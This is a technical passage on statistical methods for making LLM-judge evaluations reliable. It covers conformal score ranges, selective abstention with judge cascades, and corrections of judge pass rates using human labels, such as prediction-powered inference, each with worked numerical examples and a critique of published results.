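Ranges with 90% coverage overall can miss the human score almost every time for some kinds of item. If a tenth of all answers are in Finnish, a judge's ranges could miss on every Finnish answer and still reach 90% by covering all the others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25.

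Kumar and colleagues found a milder case, in which LLaVA-Critic's ranges had 90% coverage overall but only 53% for the answers that people had given the lowest score. The judge scored these answers 1.67 points too high on average, so the ranges were often too high as well. A developer who uses a judge to catch bad answers would therefore get the least reliable ranges for those answers.

Coverage for each item would require

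$$P\bigl(y \in C(x) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

The condition $X = x$ means that the probability is for this particular item, not an average over all items. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each particular item without assumptions about the data. If scores can be any number, a method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every item, except items with a positive probability of occurring again exactly.

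The reason is that a new answer is almost never identical to one in the calibration set. Unless we assume that similar answers receive similar scores, the labels on other answers don't limit what the new answer's score could be. On a 1-to-5 scale, a method that must work in every possible case therefore has to include each of the five scores at least 90% of the time. Its sets would contain at least 4.5 scores on average, about as many as Gupta and Kumar found for fluency.

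Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the items. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall target to 99%. Misses would then make up at most 1% of all items, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. But the ranges become much wider, and the method needs at least 99 calibration items to produce anything narrower than the whole scale. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better while protecting every group of that size.

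### Protecting chosen groups

Stronger guarantees are possible when developers define the groups in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction divides the items into these groups and calculates a separate margin for each. Kumar and colleagues tried this with three groups of tasks, sorted by difficulty. For the easy tasks, the average width of the score range fell from 3.55 to 2.96, with coverage still above 97%. For the hard tasks, the average width rose from 3.63 to 3.78 and coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. This method requires more human labels because each group needs its own calibration items.

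The groups can also depend on the human score. That score is unknown for a new item, so the method tests each possible score separately. To decide whether a 1 belongs in the set, it compares the judge's score with the judge's errors on calibration items that people scored 1. This would protect the bad answers that LLaVA-Critic overrated, but the sets would probably be wider.

Groups often overlap, since an answer can be both long and about medicine. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that guarantees coverage for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the Mondrian approach to overlapping groups, including groups that depend on the label. In experiments in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the 2023 method produced much larger sets than necessary, partly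 because its guarantee is stronger. None of these methods guarantees coverage for a group that the developer did not think of.

### When tasks or models change

Sheng and colleagues tested what happens without exchangeability by calibrating on news summaries and then judging dialogue summaries. GPT-4o mini's ranges for consistency covered the human score only 18% of the time, with an average width of 0.54. These ranges were narrower than those for news, so they would not have warned a developer of the problem. Across three judges, four criteria and both directions of transfer, coverage reached 90% in only one of 24 cases before the researchers adjusted the ends of the ranges.

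Calibration data can still be useful if only the mix of tasks changes. Suppose news makes up 80% of the calibration set but only 20% of the new items, and dialogue makes up the rest of each. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for a method that weights the calibration items in each group to match the new mix. The guarantee requires the distribution of items within each group to stay the same, and the method cannot be used for a task missing from the calibration set, as dialogue was in the experiment by Sheng and colleagues.

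Other methods use unlabelled examples of the new items to estimate how the data have shifted. These can detect that the new texts are longer or cover other subjects, but not that people now judge the same kind of text more strictly.

Replacing the judge is easier than changing the task because the human scores in the calibration set remain valid. The developer can run the new judge on the same items and calculate new residuals without collecting more labels. Changing the model that writes the answers takes more work because people have to label a new sample.

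## Letting a judge abstain and pass hard cases on

A score range is little help to a developer who needs a plain verdict, such as which of two answers is better. The judge can instead give a verdict only when it is confident and abstain otherwise. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) call this selective evaluation in *Trust or Escalate* and show how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the developer chooses.

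The developer picks two numbers. One is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the judged items, $\alpha$. The other is the error level $\delta$, the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that is too loose. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

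With $\delta$ at 10%, this holds for at least nine calibration sets in ten. Conformal coverage is a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

Suppose a developer has 500 comparisons with human labels, accepts 10% disagreement and sets the error level at 10%. At a threshold of 90% confidence, the judge gives verdicts on 200 of them, and 10 disagree with the human label. The observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher if the calibration set happened to be easy. If the true rate were 7.6%, a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer disagreements only one time in ten. The developer can therefore be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 7.6%, which is below the 10% limit.

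In general, for $k$ disagreements among $n$ confident verdicts, the upper bound is

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\bigl\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\bigr\}$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ verdicts if each disagrees with probability $R$. A spreadsheet can calculate it as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

The developer repeats this calculation for looser thresholds:

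| Confidence threshold | Items judged | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 85% | 260 | 18 | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| 80% | 320 | 27 | 8.4% | 10.8% |

Testing stops at 80%, where the bound first exceeds 10%. The developer therefore uses an 85% threshold, at which the judge gives a verdict on 52% of items.

The order of the tests matters because each one has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that is too loose. If the developer tested twenty thresholds and kept the loosest that passed, these chances could add up. If the developer instead tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one tested passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The strictest threshold must also let through at least 22 items, because with 21 the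 bound stays above 10% even if there are no disagreements.

### Imitating several annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but with a poor score the judge has to abstain on most items. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities and stated confidence were both far too high, so they developed Simulated Annotators, in which the judge sees five examples of one person's past choices and predicts that person's verdict on a new item. The judge repeats this for five people, and the method averages the predicted probabilities. If the average is 70% for answer A, the verdict is A with 70% confidence.

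On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 9.5 points, from 21.7 with token probabilities. Its score for ranking errors rose from 64% to 72%. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller judge, calibration error fell from 37.4 points to 7.5.

Most of GPT-4-turbo's improvement in calibration had little to do with imitating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, calibration error still fell to 11.3 points. Averaging over varied prompts may therefore account for 10.4 points of the 12.2-point improvement. This is useful for developers whose datasets have only one label per item, since they cannot show the judge how individual people differ.

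### From cheap judges to expensive ones

Judges that can abstain can also form a cascade. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B evaluated every item first, GPT-3.5-turbo evaluated those on which Mistral abstained, and GPT-4-turbo evaluated those on which both abstained. If GPT-4-turbo also abstained, the item got no verdict.

Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on the items that the earlier judges abstained on. With three judges, each threshold is tested at a third of the overall error level, so the chance that any of them is too loose stays below 10%. If all three thresholds are safe, the cascade is safe too, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates. The smaller error level makes each test stricter, so ten disagreements among 200 verdicts now give an upper bound of 8.7% on the disagreement rate instead of 7.6%.

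Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. They calibrated on 500 items and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of items judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, loosest threshold with observed disagreement under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
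| Cascade, using the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second method judged about as many items as the cascade but missed the target in more than half the runs, because it left no margin for an unlucky calibration set.

On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo agreed with users about 78% of the time when it judged every item. The cascade reached over 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of items, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of those verdicts. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of items. These models date from 2023 and 2024. A judge whose confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its errors would abstain less often for the same target.

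The cascade is not always cheaper than having GPT-4-turbo judge every item once. With five simulated annotators and the 85% target, it cost 2.8 times as much. With one, it cost about a third less and still judged 60.9% of items.

Jung and colleagues also tested the cascade on different chatbots from those in the calibration set. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although with the 85% target it judged only 55.4% of items. This change is milder than the switch from news to dialogue that made conformal ranges fail, because both sets of answers came from the same website.

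The items on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena items. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the cascade judged, and 81.5% did on items where it abstained. So if a developer passes an abstained item to one person, the answer may reflect only that person's taste. Ranking items by the judge's ignorance, where a good estimate exists, would help identify those for which a human label is informative.

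### Newer ways to abstain less

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changed both the confidence score and the rule for choosing a threshold. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the probabilities. If the judge prefers answer A with 90% probability when A comes first but 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%, so a judge swayed by the order counts as unsure. Each comparison takes two calls, while Simulated Annotators needs five. On MT-Bench, the error ranking score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rose from 60% with Simulated Annotators to 78% with this method. The method requires token probabilities, which many providers no longer release.

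The rule for the threshold is simpler than the binomial bound. With $n$ confident verdicts and $k$ disagreements in the calibration set, a threshold passes if

$$\frac{k+1}{n} \le \alpha$$

For 200 verdicts and a limit of 10%, this allows 19 disagreements, while the binomial bound allows 14. The method then takes the loosest threshold that passes. The table shows the share of items judged with this limit, averaged over 1,000 random splits:

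| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Badshah and colleagues report that their method accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler rule with no safety margin. That gain must come from the new confidence score, because adding a safety margin to the same score can only reduce the number of verdicts accepted.

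They also state a theorem that the error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over calibration sets, never exceeds the limit. This is too strong. Suppose the limit is 10% and a judge is wrong on 12% of items, however confident it is. Accepted verdicts will then be wrong 12% of the time, so the theorem could only be true if the method never accepted any. But the method accepts some whenever the judge is right on its ten most confident calibration items, which happens 28% of the time ($0.88^{10}$). The rule worked well in the experiments, where more confident verdicts were more often right, but a developer who needs a guarantee should use the binomial bound.

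*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reduces abstention by letting an unsure judge search the web. The judge decides whether answers to factual questions are correct without seeing reference answers. If it is unsure, it reads the top three search results and tries again with a second threshold. On one set of questions, with an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of items that a Qwen3-8B judge could decide from 7% to 82%. When the answers came from a stronger model, the share rose only from 22% to 47%. With a limit of 5%, none of the four judges could decide more than about 1% of those questions, even with search.

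Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. The thresholds still worked when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and got largely different pages. However, the proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main experiments tried many pairs and kept the pair that let the judge decide the most items. This requires a stricter bound, which the researchers report separately.

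*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends selective evaluation to choosing the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With that many options, the judge's probability is spread out, so its confidence is a weaker sign that it is right. The method uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that contains people's favourite answer 90% of the time. The judge then picks a winner from the shortlist only if that answer's lead is large enough. With ten summaries to choose from and a target of 81%, GPT-OSS-120B judged 70% of items and met the target in 96.8% of runs. With a single threshold, it judged 56% of items and met the target in 76.4% of runs.

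This comparison is doubtful. An uninformative confidence score should make a judge abstain more, but it should not break the guarantee, because the guarantee from testing thresholds in order does not depend on confident verdicts being better. Some figures also contradict each other. With a single threshold, Llama-3-8B's agreement on Chatbot Arena averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it supposedly met the 81% target in 47.6% of runs. Results with that average and spread could reach 81% in at most about 13% of runs.

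### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees concern agreement with human labels, which may be wrong or hide disagreement among raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when raters disagree, comparing judges with a pooled label often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people. In the Chatbot Arena experiments, the label was a single user's vote. Like conformal coverage, the guarantee also holds only on average, so a judge can meet it and still be unreliable on one kind of question.

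High agreement does not ensure a correct ranking of models either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the reference labels on a share $r$ of items can overstate or understate a model's score by up to $1-r$. It can therefore reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by less than $2(1-r)$, by overstating one score and understating the other. At 90% agreement, that is 20 points, while leading models often differ by only a few.

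Abstention can distort a ranking even if every accepted verdict is correct. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions, and people prefer each one's answers to a rival's on 50 of them. The judge abstains on 30 questions for each chatbot. For the first, it abstains on 15 wins and 15 losses, which leaves 35 wins in 70 verdicts, or 50%. The second chatbot writes tersely, and the judge's confidence is low on its wins but not its losses. All 30 abstentions are wins, which leaves 20 wins in 70 verdicts, or 29%. The second chatbot looks much worse, even though every verdict matches people's preferences and the judge abstained equally often for both.

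A developer can avoid this bias by having people judge the undecided items and counting their verdicts along with the judge's. The cascade left 44% of comparisons undecided on TL;DR, and at that rate a million comparisons would require 440,000 human verdicts. The developer could instead have people label a random sample of the undecided items and give each label more weight.

### When the stronger judge makes the same mistake

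Passing an item to a stronger model is cheaper than passing it to a person, but it improves the verdict only if the stronger model is right where the first judge is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this in September and October 2026, using human ratings of essays, dialogues and other texts. The first judge was JEV, the cheap commercial judge that returns only label probabilities. The paper took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and looked at how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same items.

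These three models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. Independent errors would have produced an estimated 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of JEV's errors. A second cheap judge, Perplexity's Decider, did somewhat better. The three LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its confident errors.

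Some of these errors may be reasonable minority opinions rather than mistakes. On the datasets with several raters per item, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Either way, asking another model would hardly ever have revealed that the human majority verdict was different.

A cascade would not have escalated these items anyway, because JEV was confident about them. A cascade keeps the first judge's confident verdicts and escalates the rest to a stronger judge, so it can beat the stronger judge only on items that the first judge gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. With JEV first, the best cascade for each dataset of graded ratings had at most 14 such items. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with JEV were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. When the second judge was one of the more expensive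 models, the largest gain over the best single judge of either price level was 1.7 points.

On seven of nine datasets, a cascade that started with JEV matched the most accurate of the three LLM judges for less than half its cost. This fits the results of Jung and colleagues, whose cascade used cheap models for most verdicts and met its target by abstaining on the hard ones.

A calibrated cascade keeps its guarantee even when its judges share errors, because the human labels in the calibration set expose them. If a stronger judge repeats the weaker one's mistakes, it will often disagree with those labels, so its threshold will become stricter or no threshold will pass. The cascade then leaves more items for people. Developers who calibrate one model against another's verdicts don't have this protection, since nearly all of JEV's confident errors would have counted as correct. To find such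 errors, people need to label some of the judge's confident verdicts as well as the items it passes to them.

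## Correcting a judge's totals with a small set of human labels

A developer who only wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable doesn't need the judge to be right about every answer. If people label a random sample of the answers, the developer can estimate how far off the judge's total is and correct it, without finding out which verdicts on the unlabeled answers were wrong. Abstention, by contrast, makes individual verdicts more reliable but can distort the total.

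### Why a raw pass rate misleads

Suppose that people would accept 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It passes 540 of the 600 good answers and 120 of the 400 bad ones. The judge's pass rate is therefore 66%, although the true rate is 60%. The size and direction of the error depend on how good the chatbot is:

| True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Error |
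|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

This judge overrates weak chatbots and underrates strong ones, so a real improvement of 10 points looks like 6. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not reduce this error.

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $p$ the judge's pass rate, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. Then

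$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, the correction gives $(0.66 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.36/0.6$, which is the true 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening in 1978. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is the rate at which the judge passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones, here 90% minus 30%. A judge with a $J$ of zero passes both equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality.

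The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

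where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has seen, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of calibration answers that people accepted and rejected. The first term comes from the limited number of judge verdicts, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. The full method also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so a judge that makes no mistakes on a small sample does not count as perfect.

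Suppose the judge evaluates 10,000 answers and people label another 200, accepting 120. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 51% to 69%. The raw interval, which ignores the judge's errors, runs only from 65% to 67% but excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates at 21 true pass rates. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw interval almost never did, except where the judge's errors cancelled out.

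The interval stays wide because there are few human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the margin of error in the example would only fall from 8.7 to 8.6 points. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 points wide, but there the judge passes 30% of all answers, the same rate at which it passes bad ones. The estimated pass rate is therefore zero, and the interval is cut off at zero, which removes its lower half. At a true pass rate of 60%, an interval that narrow would take about 600 labels with the same judge.

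The developer could also ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels directly, which would give a margin of 6.8 points. In this example, that is more precise than the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even at a true pass rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%.

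None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction makes better use of the same labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, only the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts:

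1. The developer calculates the judge's pass rate on the answers without human labels. In the example, this is 66%.
2. On the 200 labelled answers, the developer counts the judge's errors in each direction. The judge fails 12 of the 120 good answers and passes 24 of the 80 bad ones.
3. The mean human-minus-judge difference is $(12 - 24)/200$, or −6 points.
4. Adding this to the judge's pass rate gives 60%.

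If the labelled answers are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, whatever errors the judge makes. But a poor judge can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because when the judge's and human's verdicts are only weakly related, the difference between them varies more than the human's verdicts do.

The weighted version avoids this problem. It starts from the human pass rate on the labelled answers and uses the judge only to check whether that sample was unusually good or bad:

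$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the human pass rate on the labelled answers, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled answers and on the labelled ones. Suppose people pass 64% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 70% of them but 66% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled answers were probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be below 64%. With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.64, the estimate is $64 + 0.64 \times (66 - 70)$, or 61.4%.

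A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's:

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}$$

where $y$ is the human label, $\hat y$ the judge's verdict and $m$ the number of labelled answers. If the judge is uninformative, the covariance is zero and the method falls back on the human labels.

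With very few labels, the developer cannot estimate the weight well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference can then be less accurate than classical statistics. The paper's software requires at least 15 labelled items. In its simulations, nine common statistical tests with this correction kept their false-positive rates at the intended level. The same tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that did not exist.

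### Which correction is more precise

The sensitivity–specificity correction is another case of the weighted formula. When both error rates come from the same labelled sample, it is equivalent to a weight of $1/J$, which is 1.67 in the example. The methods therefore differ only in how strongly they react to the judge. With 200 human labels and 10,000 other verdicts, the example gives:

| Method | Weight | 95% margin of error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
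|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.8 points | 200 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.63 | 5.4 points | 321 |
| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 1 | 5.9 points | 265 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 1.67 | 8.7 points | 121 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds in general. With a random labelled sample and pass-or-fail verdicts, unweighted prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than the sensitivity–specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. The weighted version has the lowest variance any standard method can achieve. The gap grows quickly as judges get worse, because a small $J$ means a very large weight. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the sensitivity–specificity correction's intervals were about ten times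 as wide as the weighted method's.

They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three rival models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and each estimate used human labels for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with weighted prediction-powered inference, 35 to 44 with the unweighted version, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity–specificity correction. In three of the six pairings of judge and rival, the raw win rate was so biased that its interval never contained the true rate.

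This is good evidence that the weighted method is better than the other corrections, but not that using these judges helps. The standard formula gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone. The judges' estimated $J$ ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, so they could add little even with the best method.

### Reusing labels from another model

Developers often test new models and would rather not collect new labels for each one. The sensitivity–specificity correction can reuse old labels if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the labelled answers come from an old chatbot with a true pass rate of 30%, and the judge passes 48% of that chatbot's answers. The new chatbot has a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge passes 66% of its answers. Unweighted prediction-powered inference would subtract the old difference of 18 points and estimate the new chatbot's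 pass rate at 48%. The weighted version would do worse, at about 39%. The sensitivity–specificity correction would give the correct rate of 60%.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations that fixed the true pass rate at 50% for the test answers and varied it between 25% and 75% for the calibration answers. Only the sensitivity–specificity correction stayed unbiased across that range.

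But the judge's error rates may change. Suppose the new chatbot's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge passes half of them instead of 30%. It now passes 74% of all answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives 73%, although the true rate is still 60%. The extra passes raised the judge's pass rate by 8 points, and dividing by a $J$ of 0.6 turned this into an error of 13 points. With a $J$ of 0.2, the same 8 points would become an error of 40 points.

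James Fiedler studied this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and two judges decided whether the answers were correct. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

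| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

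In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates placed it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that ruled out a tie. The judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but it needed twice as many labels and made the interval useless. Weighted prediction-powered inference correctly placed Gemma ahead with no more labels than the shared correction, though its interval narrowly excluded the true difference. When the judge is this poor, the weighted method relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those by chance.

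Fiedler recommends that developers report $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ between models, before they trust a comparison. These figures would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. Yet in mathematics the shared correction still found a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. A small difference in error rates is enough to produce a false winner when the models are close.

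Checking the error rates also requires human labels for every model, so reusing old rates saves much less labeling. If a developer can label a random sample of each model's answers, weighted prediction-powered inference is the better choice. The sensitivity–specificity correction is mainly useful when new labels are unavailable and developers have good reason to think the judge's error rates are similar on the old and new answers.

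### How many human labels a judge can save

Even the best correction leaves some uncertainty that more judge verdicts cannot remove, because the verdicts only partly predict the human labels. In the running example, a human label has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Of the answers the judge passes, 82% are good, and of those it fails, 18% are good, so knowing the verdict reduces the variance to about 0.148 on average. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human label is therefore worth at most $0.24/0.148$, or about 1.6 labels without a judge.

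In general, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. The largest possible saving is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

A saving of 2 means that 100 human labels with a judge give the same precision as 200 without one. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can exceed this limit if the labelled items are a random sample. Weighted prediction-powered inference approaches the limit as the number of judge verdicts grows.

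Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two.

To see why, suppose that a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and that the judge also makes 5 errors. In the best case, the judge fails all 5 wrong answers and mistakenly fails 5 correct ones. The 90 answers it passes are then all correct, while the 10 it fails are half correct and half wrong. The variance falls from $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ to $0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, a factor of 1.9. As the model's score approaches 100%, this best-case factor approaches 2.

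In the worst case, the judge makes its 5 errors on the model's 5 wrong answers, so it passes every answer and saves no human labels. Real judges often err more on the model's wrong answers because they share errors with the models they mark. Dorner and colleagues also considered questions with two possible answers and a model that correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The saving is then at most 12.5%, because the judge passes all the model's wrong answers.

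They calculated the largest possible savings for models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The saving stayed below a factor of two, and often far below, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' votes as reference labels, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the same limit applies to a 2026 judge evaluating a 2026 model that is at least as good at the task.

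*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates what share of the top four results in a product search are relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. The verdicts cost $946, but using only 3,000 queries, or 100 for each human-labelled one, gave almost the same precision, so 95% of that money added very little.

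A modest gain can still be useful. Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 judged queries to rank three versions of a working search system. The raw verdicts could not separate the versions because the judge overrated all three. The corrected estimates separated them, and a live test with customers confirmed the order.

### Why agreement rates mislead

The judge in the running example agrees with people on 82% of answers ($0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7$), about as often as two people agree in many studies. Yet it reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of only 1.6.

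Another judge with the same agreement rate could be worthless. Suppose people accept 90% of a chatbot's answers, and the judge passes a random 90% without reading them. They agree on 82% of the answers, made up of the 81% that both accept and the 1% that both reject. The judge's pass rate is exactly right, but the developer can't know that without human labels. Because the judge's verdicts contain no information about which answers people would accept, the developer needs as many of those labels as without the judge.

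Dorner and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%. They suggest the average of sensitivity and specificity as a better measure. It is 80% for the first judge and 50% for the random one. If $a$ is this average and $b$ is the model's true score, then

$$4b(1-b)(2a-1)^2 \;\le\; \rho^2 \;\le\; |2a-1|$$

For the first judge, the largest possible saving is therefore between about 1.5 and 2.5. In tests on real models, the actual saving was usually close to 1.5.

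Agreement is an equally poor guide to whether a judge will rank models correctly. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and marks a model's answer as correct when it matches the judge's own. On the other 20 questions, it therefore marks wrong answers as correct. Models A and B both get the judge's 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 10. A shares 15 of the judge's errors and scores 95, while B shares 10 and scores 90. The judge ranks A above B even though B is more accurate, and it would completely reverse the ranking of any set of models that all get those 80 questions right.

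On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time, judge Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some wrong answers corrected. The resulting ranking was badly distorted, as was the ranking when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten best real models on the leaderboard.

A judge that agrees with people at a rate of $r$ is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. To guarantee the order of two models that are two percentage points apart, the judge would need to agree with people on more than 99% of each model's answers.

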